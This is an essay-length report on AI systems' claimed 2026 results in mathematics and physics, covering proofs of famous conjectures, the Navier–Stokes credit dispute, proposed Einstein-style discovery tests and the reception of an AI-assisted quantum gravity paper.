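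Rubinstein is also writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The second draft, dated 22 November, was 265 pages long and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, without yet proving any of them outright. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. De Toffoli and Duede don't call work in this state a "proof", but mathematicians have begun trying to understand it.

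### Other results from 2026

Claude had already made progress on the hypothesis that summer. Mathematicians who can't prove that all the zeros lie on the line can try to prove that many do. Brian Conrey reached 40 per cent in 1989, and by 2020 others had raised this only to just under 42 per cent. A paper by Claude (2026) moved the figure above 67 per cent that August, as Youness Lamzouri announced for a talk in Bonn. The paper is only 34 pages long and uses a theorem about matrices from the 1850s. According to its first page, the argument is Claude's, while Jarred Sumner chose the problem and guided the investigation. The result shows that a machine's proof can be short and use familiar mathematics in a way specialists had missed.

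In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published the algorithm that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis and a similar hypothesis about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The standard method for finding these routes takes about n³ steps for n points, and the new one takes about n<sup>2.9995</sup>. For some thirty years, computer scientists had argued that a problem was hard by showing that a faster method for it would lead to a much faster method for 3SUM. Such arguments are now considerably weaker, because a faster method for 3SUM exists.

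On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that there are no exotic spheres in four dimensions. The ordinary four-dimensional sphere is the set of points at a fixed distance from a centre in five-dimensional space. An exotic sphere is a space that can be continuously stretched into the ordinary sphere, but not without creases or corners. John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, but nobody knew whether any existed in four. OpenAI's model constructed them, and Lean has checked the main result, as GeekRadar (2026) reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. Grigori Perelman's proof of 2002–2003 settled Poincaré's original conjecture, which is about three dimensions.

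Machines now also score near the maximum on some tests written for them. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The problem writers already knew the answers, so the score is weaker evidence of originality than a proof of an open conjecture.

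### Thirty-two famous problems

In early December 2026, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* ranked problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed had been solved in the previous six months. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the most in any single earlier year was four. This count is more systematic than a list of impressive results, which could mislead if machines had solved only the famous problems that happened to suit them.

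Counting mentions is a sensible way to avoid choosing problems after the fact, though it measures fame better than depth. A conjecture with a memorable name, or one that many other theorems assume, will rank above an equally deep question that only a few specialists discuss. The count also treats a problem that needed one clever construction the same as one that needed a long theory. But these biases would have affected earlier years too, so they can't easily explain such a large jump.

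Among the top 300 problems in the analysis, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the previous decade. This counts against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. A single number can disprove a statement about all numbers, so a fast enough search might succeed without much insight. The Riemann hypothesis fits the finding, since no search through examples could have proved it.

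It is also harder to argue that this problem was chosen because it was easy for machines. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who pointed out that people had named it in advance more often than any other problem as a warning sign of very capable AI. A week earlier, forecasters still expected it to remain open until 2035.

### Whether machines are now the best at proving conjectures

Judged by results, AI systems have surpassed the best living mathematicians at proving or disproving conjectures that others have stated. No living person has a record like the one these systems built between August and December 2026. For comparison, Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, and that one proof made him one of the most admired mathematicians of his time.

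Two objections to this judgment have some force. The first is that people helped with several of the results. Alpöge's guidance may have been essential, in which case the Riemann proof shows what an expert and a machine can do together. The dispute over who deserves credit for the Navier–Stokes results raises the same problem. But people seem to have done much less in other cases. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's comparison between Alpöge's long collaboration and OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The second objection is that, as of mid-November, many of those 377 results had not been through the full set of Buzzard's tests.

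The companies also don't disclose how many conjectures their systems tried and failed to prove, so it is hard to say how reliable the systems are or how much a proof costs. This omission matters less for judging who is best, because the theorems Wiles couldn't prove don't diminish his reputation.

Yates compares the Riemann proof with AlphaGo's move 37. Wolf's reply to that example applies here too, since people had already set the question.

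### Concepts and questions

Most of these results are what Shalyt and colleagues call new solutions. They answer questions people had already asked, using axioms that mathematicians already accept. The 3SUM algorithm and Claude's paper on zeros apply surprising methods to known problems. The exotic spheres are new objects, but topologists had defined exotic spheres decades before anyone found one in four dimensions.

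The Riemann proof is the most likely to contain a new framework. Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which suggests that it is a huge assembly of existing tools. But number theorists have long wanted to treat whole numbers more like polynomials, and the chain of theta lifts seems to do a little of that. The chain might grow into a theory if others can use it on different problems, or it might be a trick that works once, and nobody can say which until people understand the proof.

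A counterexample can also start a new subject. Milnor wasn't trying to start one when he came across exotic spheres in seven dimensions, but within a few years he and others had built a theory that classified them. It is too early to know whether the four-dimensional counterexamples will have similar consequences.

In 2000 the mathematician Timothy Gowers distinguished people who develop theories mainly to solve problems from people who solve problems mainly to understand theories. Alexander Grothendieck is a prime example of the second kind. In 1949 Weil had made conjectures that extended his version of the Riemann hypothesis to many more equations. To attack them, Grothendieck and his colleagues rebuilt the foundations of geometry on a new concept of space, the scheme, which covers both curves and the whole numbers. He compared his approach to soaking a nut until its shell opens, instead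 of using a hammer. His student Pierre Deligne completed the proof in the 1970s with an ingenious argument, and Grothendieck was reportedly disappointed that it didn't come from the broader theory he had hoped for.

Mathematicians still use schemes every day in work that has nothing to do with Weil's conjectures. A machine that could have proved those conjectures in 1949 without schemes would have been a better prover than Grothendieck, but it would have contributed less to mathematics. Similarly, Riemann's nine-page paper of 1859 gave mathematicians the link between zeros and primes without proving his hypothesis. He called a proof desirable but wrote that he had set the search aside after a few failed attempts.

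There is only thin evidence of machines producing concepts and questions. In 1976 Douglas Lenat's program AM started with about a hundred simple concepts, combined them, and arrived at prime numbers and a well-known conjecture about them. Critics later argued that its success owed a lot to how Lenat had written the program and interpreted its output. From the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti produced conjectures about networks, and mathematicians published papers on many of them. In 2021 a neural network from DeepMind helped mathematicians notice a relation between two ways of describing knots, and they then proved it. These programs found patterns among quantities that people had chosen to study.

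No machine is known to have produced a question that mathematicians went on to pursue as they pursued Riemann's. This is only limited evidence that machines can't do so. AI companies have trained their systems on problems with definite answers and aimed them at famous conjectures, so few people have looked for good questions from them. It can also take decades to recognise a good question, and the systems that produced the results of 2026 are only months old. Machines clearly match the greatest mathematicians at proving theorems, but there is no comparable evidence yet that they match Riemann or Grothendieck as a source of ideas.

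### Why mathematics is unlike most sciences

Exact checking has made this progress possible, both in training the models and in sorting the output of thousands of agents. The cost of putting a proof into Lean has also collapsed. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from an old rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the 166 pages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper would need

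166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours

of human work. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Cook calls this a saving of four orders of magnitude, though he is comparing hours of labour with hours on the clock, and many agents may have worked at once.

Human checking is slow and can go wrong. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes mathematicians who find a tiny error in their work, rebuild the theorem and then find more errors. With Lean, researchers can establish that a result is correct before they explain it. A post on Computational Complexity (2026) notes that some now use it to claim a theorem before they write it up properly.

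Even in mathematics, the checking covers only what is in the code. Torres cites Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper doesn't correspond to the written argument. The theorem can be true even if the paper people read contains a mistake. Lean also doesn't assess whether a definition is worth making. It accepts a pointless concept as readily as Grothendieck's schemes if the code obeys the rules.

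Other sciences have no equivalent of Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. A biologist can't compile a claim about a drug, and has to wait to see whether patients get better. Physicists can use Lean to check that a prediction follows from a theory, but only observation can show whether the prediction is true. When Einstein began work on gravity in 1907, the problem was to find the equations of general relativity, so nobody could have given them to a machine to prove.

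## Evidence from attempts to have machines invent a physical theory

The Einstein test would check whether a machine could make a great discovery if it knew only what people knew beforehand. Nobody seems to have run the full test yet, but researchers have tried small versions using old books and made-up laws of physics. In November 2026 a physicist published a quantum theory of gravity that he developed with an AI model, so critics now have a real candidate theory to examine.

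### BACON

Pat Langley started BACON, an early law-finding program, in the 1970s and developed it with Herbert Simon and others at Carnegie Mellon University. It searched tables of measurements using a few simple rules. BACON divided one quantity by another if they rose together, and multiplied them if one rose while the other fell. When a column had the same value in every row, it reported a law.

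These rules lead to Kepler's law of planetary years. In this table, D is a planet's distance from the Sun and P is the length of its year, both compared with the Earth's:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program calculates D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

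Kepler had a harder job because he had to choose the two columns of numbers himself. In 1596 he proposed that the planets' orbits fit around a nest of regular solids, and he didn't find his third law until 1618. Simon later gave university students the same kind of numbers without saying what they measured, and some of them found the law within about an hour. So a short search can find a law once somebody has picked the right quantities, but picking them may take most of the effort in discovering a law.

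### The Einstein test

In May 2026 five researchers, including the computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone, proposed a protocol for testing modern systems. The developers hand over the design of their system and its training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a historical discovery, so the developers can't prepare for it. The committee gathers what people knew before that discovery and removes anything later, and the system may learn only from this collection. The testers tell the system which problem troubled scientists at the time. If it requests a measurement that scientists of the period could have made, the testers supply the result. The system passes if it produces a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

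Hassabis suggested a simpler version in February 2026. He would train a model on everything known up to 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds, because a model could read Einstein's 1907 account of the equivalence principle, the step that Zahavy thinks language models can't take. The model would still have to turn to curved geometry and find the right equations, but it could pass without taking that step on its own. A cutoff at the end of 1906 would test whether it can.

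The Harel protocol has a different problem with special relativity. Lorentz's theory of 1904 already agreed with Einstein's on the experiments of the day, so a machine could restate Lorentz's theory from its training data and appear to pass. The committee would have to check whether the machine had dropped the ether, a change that does not affect the predicted measurements.

Hindsight can also affect how testers state the problem. Harel and his colleagues suggest asking a system with the knowledge of 1904 to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody had observed this effect by then, and the first direct measurement came in 1938. Physicists learned to look for it from the theory the machine is supposed to find. A fairer prompt would describe the Michelson–Morley experiment, although even that reveals which of the many puzzles in the physics of 1904 would turn out to matter.

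### Models that have read only old text

A historical-cutoff model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis is a small one, with 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. Hla gave it the results of landmark experiments and asked it to explain them. Some of its answers included the ideas that light consists of definite amounts of energy and that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla thought the model was too small to reason properly, though he saw glimpses of intuition.

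Those are the right words for the beginnings of quantum theory and general relativity. To judge them, one would need to see all the other explanations the model gave. If a model offers a hundred ideas, a reader who knows modern physics will notice the one that turned out to be right. Newton had also thought that light consists of particles, so the old books already contained a related idea. Einstein went further with his version in 1905 by working out how the energy of electrons knocked out of metal should depend on the frequency of the light, a relationship Millikan could then measure.

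A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, raise Hassabis's question about general relativity but don't report an attempt to answer it. Talkie is unsuitable for that test because books from the 1920s explain the theory. Levine and colleagues suggest testing such models on later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines or the 1942 patent behind the photocopier.

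Physics also offers a good test for talkie. In 1928 Paul Dirac published an equation for the electron that had unwanted extra solutions. In a 1931 paper he concluded that they described a new particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge, and experimenters found it the following year. He wrote both papers in English. Someone could give talkie the equation and ask what the extra solutions mean.

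The tests so far are more modest. Levine and colleagues gave models of this kind a few examples of Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked for new programs. With 100 tries at each problem, the models solved only a small share, far fewer than similar models trained on the modern web. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. No text from 1930 contains Python, so the model went beyond its training text, but not very far.

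### Why old text makes a weak Einstein

The main obstacle is the amount of text. Meta trained Llama 3, a model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as talkie had. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, though a cutoff of 1906 would leave fewer. They expect the pre-1931 text to be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which often got simple arithmetic wrong.

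Much of the text also contains many errors, because software has to read it from scanned pages. For the same amount of computing, models trained on the raw output learned only 30 per cent as well as models trained on text that people had typed out, though simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. A model that read only English would also miss much of what Einstein could read. He published in German, and the mathematics of curved spaces that Grossmann showed him came partly from a long paper that two Italians had written in French.

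Einstein needed to read far less. If a book has about 130,000 tokens, Hla's collection would fill about 170,000 books, which would take more than 450 years to read at one a day. The shortage therefore comes from how language models learn, not from a lack of evidence in the libraries of 1900. This is a fair reason to doubt that such models can match Einstein, though he also had teachers, laboratories and a body to learn from.

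Later knowledge also leaks into talkie. An earlier version knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the full version knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany. This can happen when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when an old book has a modern introduction. Software that reads scans more accurately also sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers while training it to hold a conversation, and after this training the earlier version spoke in lists like a web page.

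A reference to Roosevelt is easy to spot, but a leak of later physics might be a single footnote on curved space in a reprint of Newton. It could even be a modern way of describing a problem that contains no later facts.

### What passing or failing would mean

Suppose a model trained only on text up to 1906 proposed the equivalence principle, developed it into a set of equations and used them to explain Mercury's orbit. Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of this would then be false, however the model did it.

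The testers would have to publish every attempt, to show how much luck was involved. If 10,000 copies of the model each proposed a theory and one was right, a great deal would depend on whether the model could pick it out. It might be able to for general relativity, because astronomers already knew about the 43 unexplained arcseconds in Mercury's orbit, and very few wrong theories would give that number without any adjustment. Darwin had no such number to aim at, so a model would find it much harder to choose among 10,000 theories about the origin of species.

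Failure would be much weaker evidence, since the model might just be too small. The testers could partly address this by setting other tasks from the same period. If a model could solve the hardest Cambridge examination problems of 1900 but never came near the equivalence principle despite many attempts, it would seem to lack something specific. If it couldn't solve the examination problems either, we could conclude almost nothing from its failure at relativity.

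### Invented worlds

Researchers can avoid both the shortage of old text and much of the leakage by inventing the physics. They can then test the best models available, because no textbook covers the invented laws. In July 2026, Zhang's *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* used three worlds. In the simplest, force equals mass times velocity, so a cart stops as soon as you stop pushing it. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics. The hardest, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics.

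A model first reads 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of what happens in a world and infers rules from them. It then restates the rules precisely enough for someone else to use, predicts what will happen in new situations, and checks its work for mistakes. Each stage uses a new session, where the model is given only the text it produced earlier. A run passes if the first three stages are correct.

Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 15 runs in each world. Six runs passed in the simplest world, six in Aristotle's and none in Decay World, although it was marked less strictly. With so few runs, six passes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate from about 16 to 68 per cent. These models are also no longer the strongest.

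The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. In Decay World, they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often got the size wrong because they reverted to real physics. In the simplest world, for example, a cart pushed with a steady force for three times as long goes three times as far, while in ours it goes nine times as far if friction is negligible. A model that partly reverted to real physics would correctly predict that the cart goes farther, but would calculate nine times the distance instead of three.

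This seems to conflict with the results from Shi and colleagues' puzzles, in which models almost never fell back on an answer that the facts excluded. The results may differ because those puzzles were new, while training text repeats Newton's mechanics an enormous number of times. Decay World is closer to Einstein's situation, because he had to give up something he had known since school.

The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. In at least two-thirds of the runs that contained an error, the model reviewed its work and reported no errors. Einstein missed his own error for two years after 1913, but eventually found it.

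Testing models on an invented world doesn't remove hindsight, because someone who knew its laws chose the observations. Like BACON, the models had to work out rules from a short list of observations meant to reveal them. They didn't have to decide which facts about a world were worth explaining.

### A quantum theory of gravity

Harel and his colleagues also describe a forward-looking version of the Einstein test, in which a machine gets everything known today and tries to make a new discovery. The answer can't leak to the machine because it isn't written down anywhere, but that also means graders have no correct answer to compare the result with.

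The closest thing to a test so far was led by a human physicist, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford University and on OpenAI's reasoning team. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a way to combine general relativity with quantum theory. He says he developed several of the calculations and proofs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens, the length of roughly 3,000 books.

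Physicists have wanted a quantum theory of gravity for about a century. The usual method treats gravity as small ripples on a fixed background and adds up corrections in powers of Newton's constant, G. Some of these corrections are infinite, and removing them would require introducing and measuring infinitely many new constants.

Chandrasekaran starts instead from a region called a causal diamond. It is defined by two events, one before the other, and contains every point that a signal no faster than light could pass through on its way from the first to the second. Its surface consists of two cones of light rays that meet at an edge. Without assuming a fixed background, he describes gravity by quantities on this surface, turns them into quantum quantities, and joins diamonds together to cover a larger spacetime.

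He claims that some of the infinities result from expanding in powers of G, and disappear if one doesn't. A toy formula shows how that could happen. Let L be a number that grows as the theory includes ever shorter distances, and consider L/(1 + GL). As L grows without limit, this approaches 1/G, which is finite. But expanding it in powers of G gives

L − GL² + G²L³ − …

and every term grows without limit. Someone working term by term would conclude that the answer was infinite. In Chandrasekaran's theory, the way gravity focuses light rays does the job of the denominator.

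The paper also claims that a diamond of limited size has only a finite number of independent quantum states, so the area of its edge can take only certain values. It recovers the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, a quarter of its area in the natural units of quantum gravity. A small correction to this formula agrees with one that Ashoke Sen calculated in 2012 by another method. At low energies the theory reduces to Einstein's equations. The theory covers only gravity without matter, so the social media posts that called it a theory of everything overstated what the paper claims.

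It is unclear how much of this GPT-6 Astra contributed. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, notes that the paper doesn't identify which steps came from the model. According to press coverage cited in the physics blog post *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (atdotde, 2026), the paper's author says he chose the question, set the physical assumptions and judged the answers. He had also worked on similar methods. The case therefore tests what a machine can do for an expert with a research programme, but provides little evidence about whether a machine could start one.

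Faisal also mentions that on 15 November OpenAI credited the same model with leading the proof behind a candidate definition of the Standard Model on a lattice (a grid of points that replaces continuous space). The definition would be a new mathematical form of a theory physicists already accept.

### How physicists received it

The warmest praise came from the two men who run OpenAI, the company that sells the model. 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra冲刺大一统理论，比黎曼猜想更震撼！奥特曼力转* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Sam Altman was grateful to have people talented enough to solve such a big problem. It also quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, calling the work a step towards a deeper understanding of the universe. The paper thanks several leading physicists for comments on a draft, but that doesn't mean they agree with it.

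Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, was much harsher. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), he calls the paper the work of a serious physicist but says it "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against each one. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle with a standard trick, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven.

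Oppenheim didn't check every detail of that count, though he knows the field well enough to be confident of the overall verdict. He also doubts the strategy of starting from a classical theory and making it quantum, and he has a rival theory of his own. It would help to see how string theory or loop quantum gravity would score on a similar list. Neither is complete, and Oppenheim says researchers have long struggled to show that loop quantum gravity reproduces general relativity.

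His specific objections matter more than the count. He accepts the classical part of the paper, where Chandrasekaran solves some of Einstein's equations on the light cones before making anything quantum. But there is more than one way to do this, and each may lead to a different quantum theory. The theory should also give the same results in any coordinates, as general relativity does, but Oppenheim says the paper assumes this without showing it. He adds that the paper calculates a black hole's entropy without counting the states that the entropy is supposed to measure, and that it relies on a proof of finiteness that assumes its conclusion.

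Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, examines that proof in detail. The argument joins pieces of spacetime and adds up a contribution from every state, and it needs the sum to settle on a finite value. In the simplest such sum, each state contributes at least a fixed positive amount c and at most 1. If there are N states, then

cN ≤ total ≤ N

so the total is finite only if N is finite. Anyone who assumes a finite total has already assumed a finite number of states.

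Mogni also questions whether there are any states to count. The paper limits the size of a diamond by limiting the reading of a "clock", which measures how far light travels along the surface to reach the edge. Gravitational waves on the surface increase the reading. In quantum theory these waves can't vanish completely, and they fluctuate more strongly over shorter distances. Mogni shows, in a simplified version of the theory, that the fluctuations push the reading past any limit as the theory includes ever shorter distances, so no state would be left inside a diamond of limited size. Physicists often subtract such fluctuations, but doing so here could make the total effect of the waves negative, and the limit on the clock might then no longer limit the area.

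This doesn't refute the paper. Mogni conjectures that the full theory has the same problem, but says that a single suitable state would prove him wrong. He concludes that the claim that the number of states is finite, and the results that depend on it, remain unproved.

Chandrasekaran has since expanded the paper from 83 pages to more than 100, and the longer version discusses some of the same difficulties. He writes that a fully rigorous proof about the clock "remains to be done". He compares his method with making everything quantum first, finds that the two agree in one simple case, and leaves the general case open. He also asks whether two theories built in this way could give different probabilities for the same measurement, a question close to Oppenheim's worry that the choice of method affects the result.

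Oppenheim says physics has nothing like Lean to separate real advances from false alarms. But the argument over this paper has so far been mostly about mathematics, and Lean can check a claim that some space has finitely many dimensions once somebody has defined the space exactly. Oppenheim and the blogger at atdotde both used Claude to help them read the paper. The blogger concluded that important issues remained, and said he would value readers' comments even more than Claude's.

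If the proofs can be repaired, the paper will have solved one of the hardest known problems in theoretical physics, but it would still be an odd example of a machine making Einstein's kind of leap. Einstein began by noticing that a familiar fact about falling bodies needed an explanation. The paper's theory starts from general relativity, keeps his basic picture of gravity, and addresses how to make it quantum, a question physicists have asked for generations.

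Physicists would then need experiments to decide. A few days before the quantum gravity paper appeared, Farmer (2026) argued in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* that a consistent theory can describe a universe that isn't ours. Farmer also distinguishes explaining a known result from predicting a new one, as general relativity did when it predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight. The quantum gravity paper has done neither yet. Nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole, so the paper's result matches the standard formula, which is another calculation, and not an observation. Sen's correction depends only on how gravity behaves at low energies, so every correct theory should reproduce it, and a match can't show which theory is right.

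Direct tests of the theory are a long way off, because quantum effects of gravity should become strong only at about a million billion times the energy of the largest particle collider. Chandrasekaran suggests checking the theory without an experiment, by calculating how two gravitons, the particles of gravity, scatter off each other. He calls this an important test and leaves it to future work.

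## Whether AI is speeding up scientists or replacing them

The doubt about GPT-6 Astra's share in the quantum gravity paper comes up in some form whenever people and machines produce a result together. One way to settle it is to ask whether the machines would have reached the result without the people who worked on it, and whether those people would have reached it without the machines.

If AI would have done just as well without the scientists, it replaced them, at least for that result. Otherwise it only sped them up. Comparing the result with what the scientists would have achieved without AI shows how much it added, which could be anything from an afternoon saved to a theorem that people would never have proved on their own.

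AI can replace scientists at one stage of a project and speed them up at another. The stages include choosing the question, finding the main idea, carrying it out, checking it and explaining it. Calculators, for example, replaced people at long division without replacing any physicists.

The answers are estimates, because nobody can rerun history, and they depend on how far back we remove people. Language models could do nothing without the human writing they learn from. But Einstein couldn't have built general relativity without Riemann's geometry either, and we still credit him with the theory. It is fair to judge a single result by removing only the people who worked on it and keeping all earlier research. To judge whether machines could replace scientists altogether, we would have to remove people for many years and see whether the machines still had good ideas to build on.

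### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Real fluids can't do this, so blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing them. The official rules allow an outside force to push the fluid, provided the force is smooth.

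In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa began to construct blowups by pure analysis, when most specialists relied on computer simulations. He developed the method with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. Tao (2026) explains that they start with a smooth flow and add a small, rapidly varying ripple. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the flow. Once the ripple dominates, it amplifies an even finer one, and infinitely many of these layers can build up in a finite time. By 2023 the pair had used this method on a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. But the forces needed for all the layers added up to a rough force. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the remaining step was to make that force smooth.

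Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge took that step for the Euler equations in August 2026, using several AI models, including Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". It passed Lean's proof check on 22 August, and they began making it readable.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. They decided to try an unreleased model on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents solved the version of the Euler problem with no outside force in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group of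 agents and pass them to the others. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a solution. It is a vortex that spirals inwards and grows longer, thinner and faster. The terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth.

### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster announced the Euler result late on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI announced its own. He said OpenAI had started work after news of his progress reached the company. OpenAI's route made him suspicious, because he knew of almost nobody else trying to solve the problem with a smooth force. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, and he wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. He added that he didn't know and wasn't accusing anyone.

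OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the company soon went further, telling The New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. Those months include August, when the pair made their breakthrough, so the denial covers their most important drafts, but it rests on the company's word. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* suggests that releasing the agents' logs would help to settle the matter.

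The two sides also disagree about authorship. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI offered to let him write up the Navier–Stokes result but wanted Alpöge left out. Bubeck replies that he never tried to deny Alpöge credit for his own work, and only thought it wrong for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. The mathematician Olga Holtz, quoted by Torres (2026) in *No. 025*, pointed out that a successful check in Lean can't settle who deserves credit.

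For the removal test, the published papers matter more than the private drafts. OpenAI's agents could read a saved copy of the internet, so they could have learned Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy without any leak. Quanta reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on that strategy. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

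### A stronger proof and a faster algorithm

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. A force of zero is smooth, so their theorem also answers the official question, and it settles the more natural version that OpenAI's proof had left open. According to Tao, they first used a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

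The equations have a symmetry that suggests how such a solution could work. If a pattern of flow obeys them, so does a copy half the size that moves twice as fast and runs through its motion in a quarter of the time. Suppose that each pattern turns into such a copy of itself. If the first stage takes one second, all the stages together take

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds

The speed doubles infinitely many times before that time is up, so it grows without limit. A copy with half the width has an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume, so the energy halves at each stage and stays finite. Tao describes this as one of the routes specialists expected to work, and says the pair used AI heavily.

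In the same month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. If every possible cable between a set of towns has a known cost, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects all the towns. In the 1990s computer scientists found a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible cables, but it depends on random choices, and for decades nobody could find one that didn't. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified what it produced.

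This statement is unusually clear about who did what, and it is credible because researchers normally gain by claiming ideas for themselves. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had published an algorithm that they proved to be as fast as any possible method based on comparing costs, though they could not say how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works only by comparing costs, theirs was already at least as fast.

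### Taking people away, stage by stage

People chose the question in all these cases, but the choice required little insight. The Clay Institute had published its list 26 years earlier, and OpenAI's researchers tried everything on it, which a program could also do. Automating the choice of a question that isn't on anyone's list would be much harder.

AI came closest to replacing scientists at finding the idea in the work on the spanning tree algorithm. By the researchers' own account, its main ideas would exist without them. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, the staff supplied little of the mathematics, since Bubeck says they had no research-level knowledge of fluid dynamics. Most of the ideas would survive without the staff. But if everyone in the field had been absent for the past ten years, the agents would have had no strategy from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa to extend, though they might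 have invented another. Bubeck said that the model solved the Euler problem by totally different means from those of Buckmaster and Alpöge, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. However, that proof also amplifies small oscillations in a smooth flow and repeats the construction at finer and finer scales, so it seems to share at least the broad strategy.

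Machines did nearly all the work of carrying out OpenAI's proof, though people redirected the agents and passed ideas between groups. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the proof took "very little human input", while Buckmaster says he learned that a whole team had been working on it. Both descriptions could be accurate, because redirecting 10,000 agents may take only a few sentences. OpenAI could test whether the agents needed that help by running them on a comparable problem without it.

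Checking needed people only to confirm that the Lean statement matched the official problem, which is a small job for a famous conjecture.

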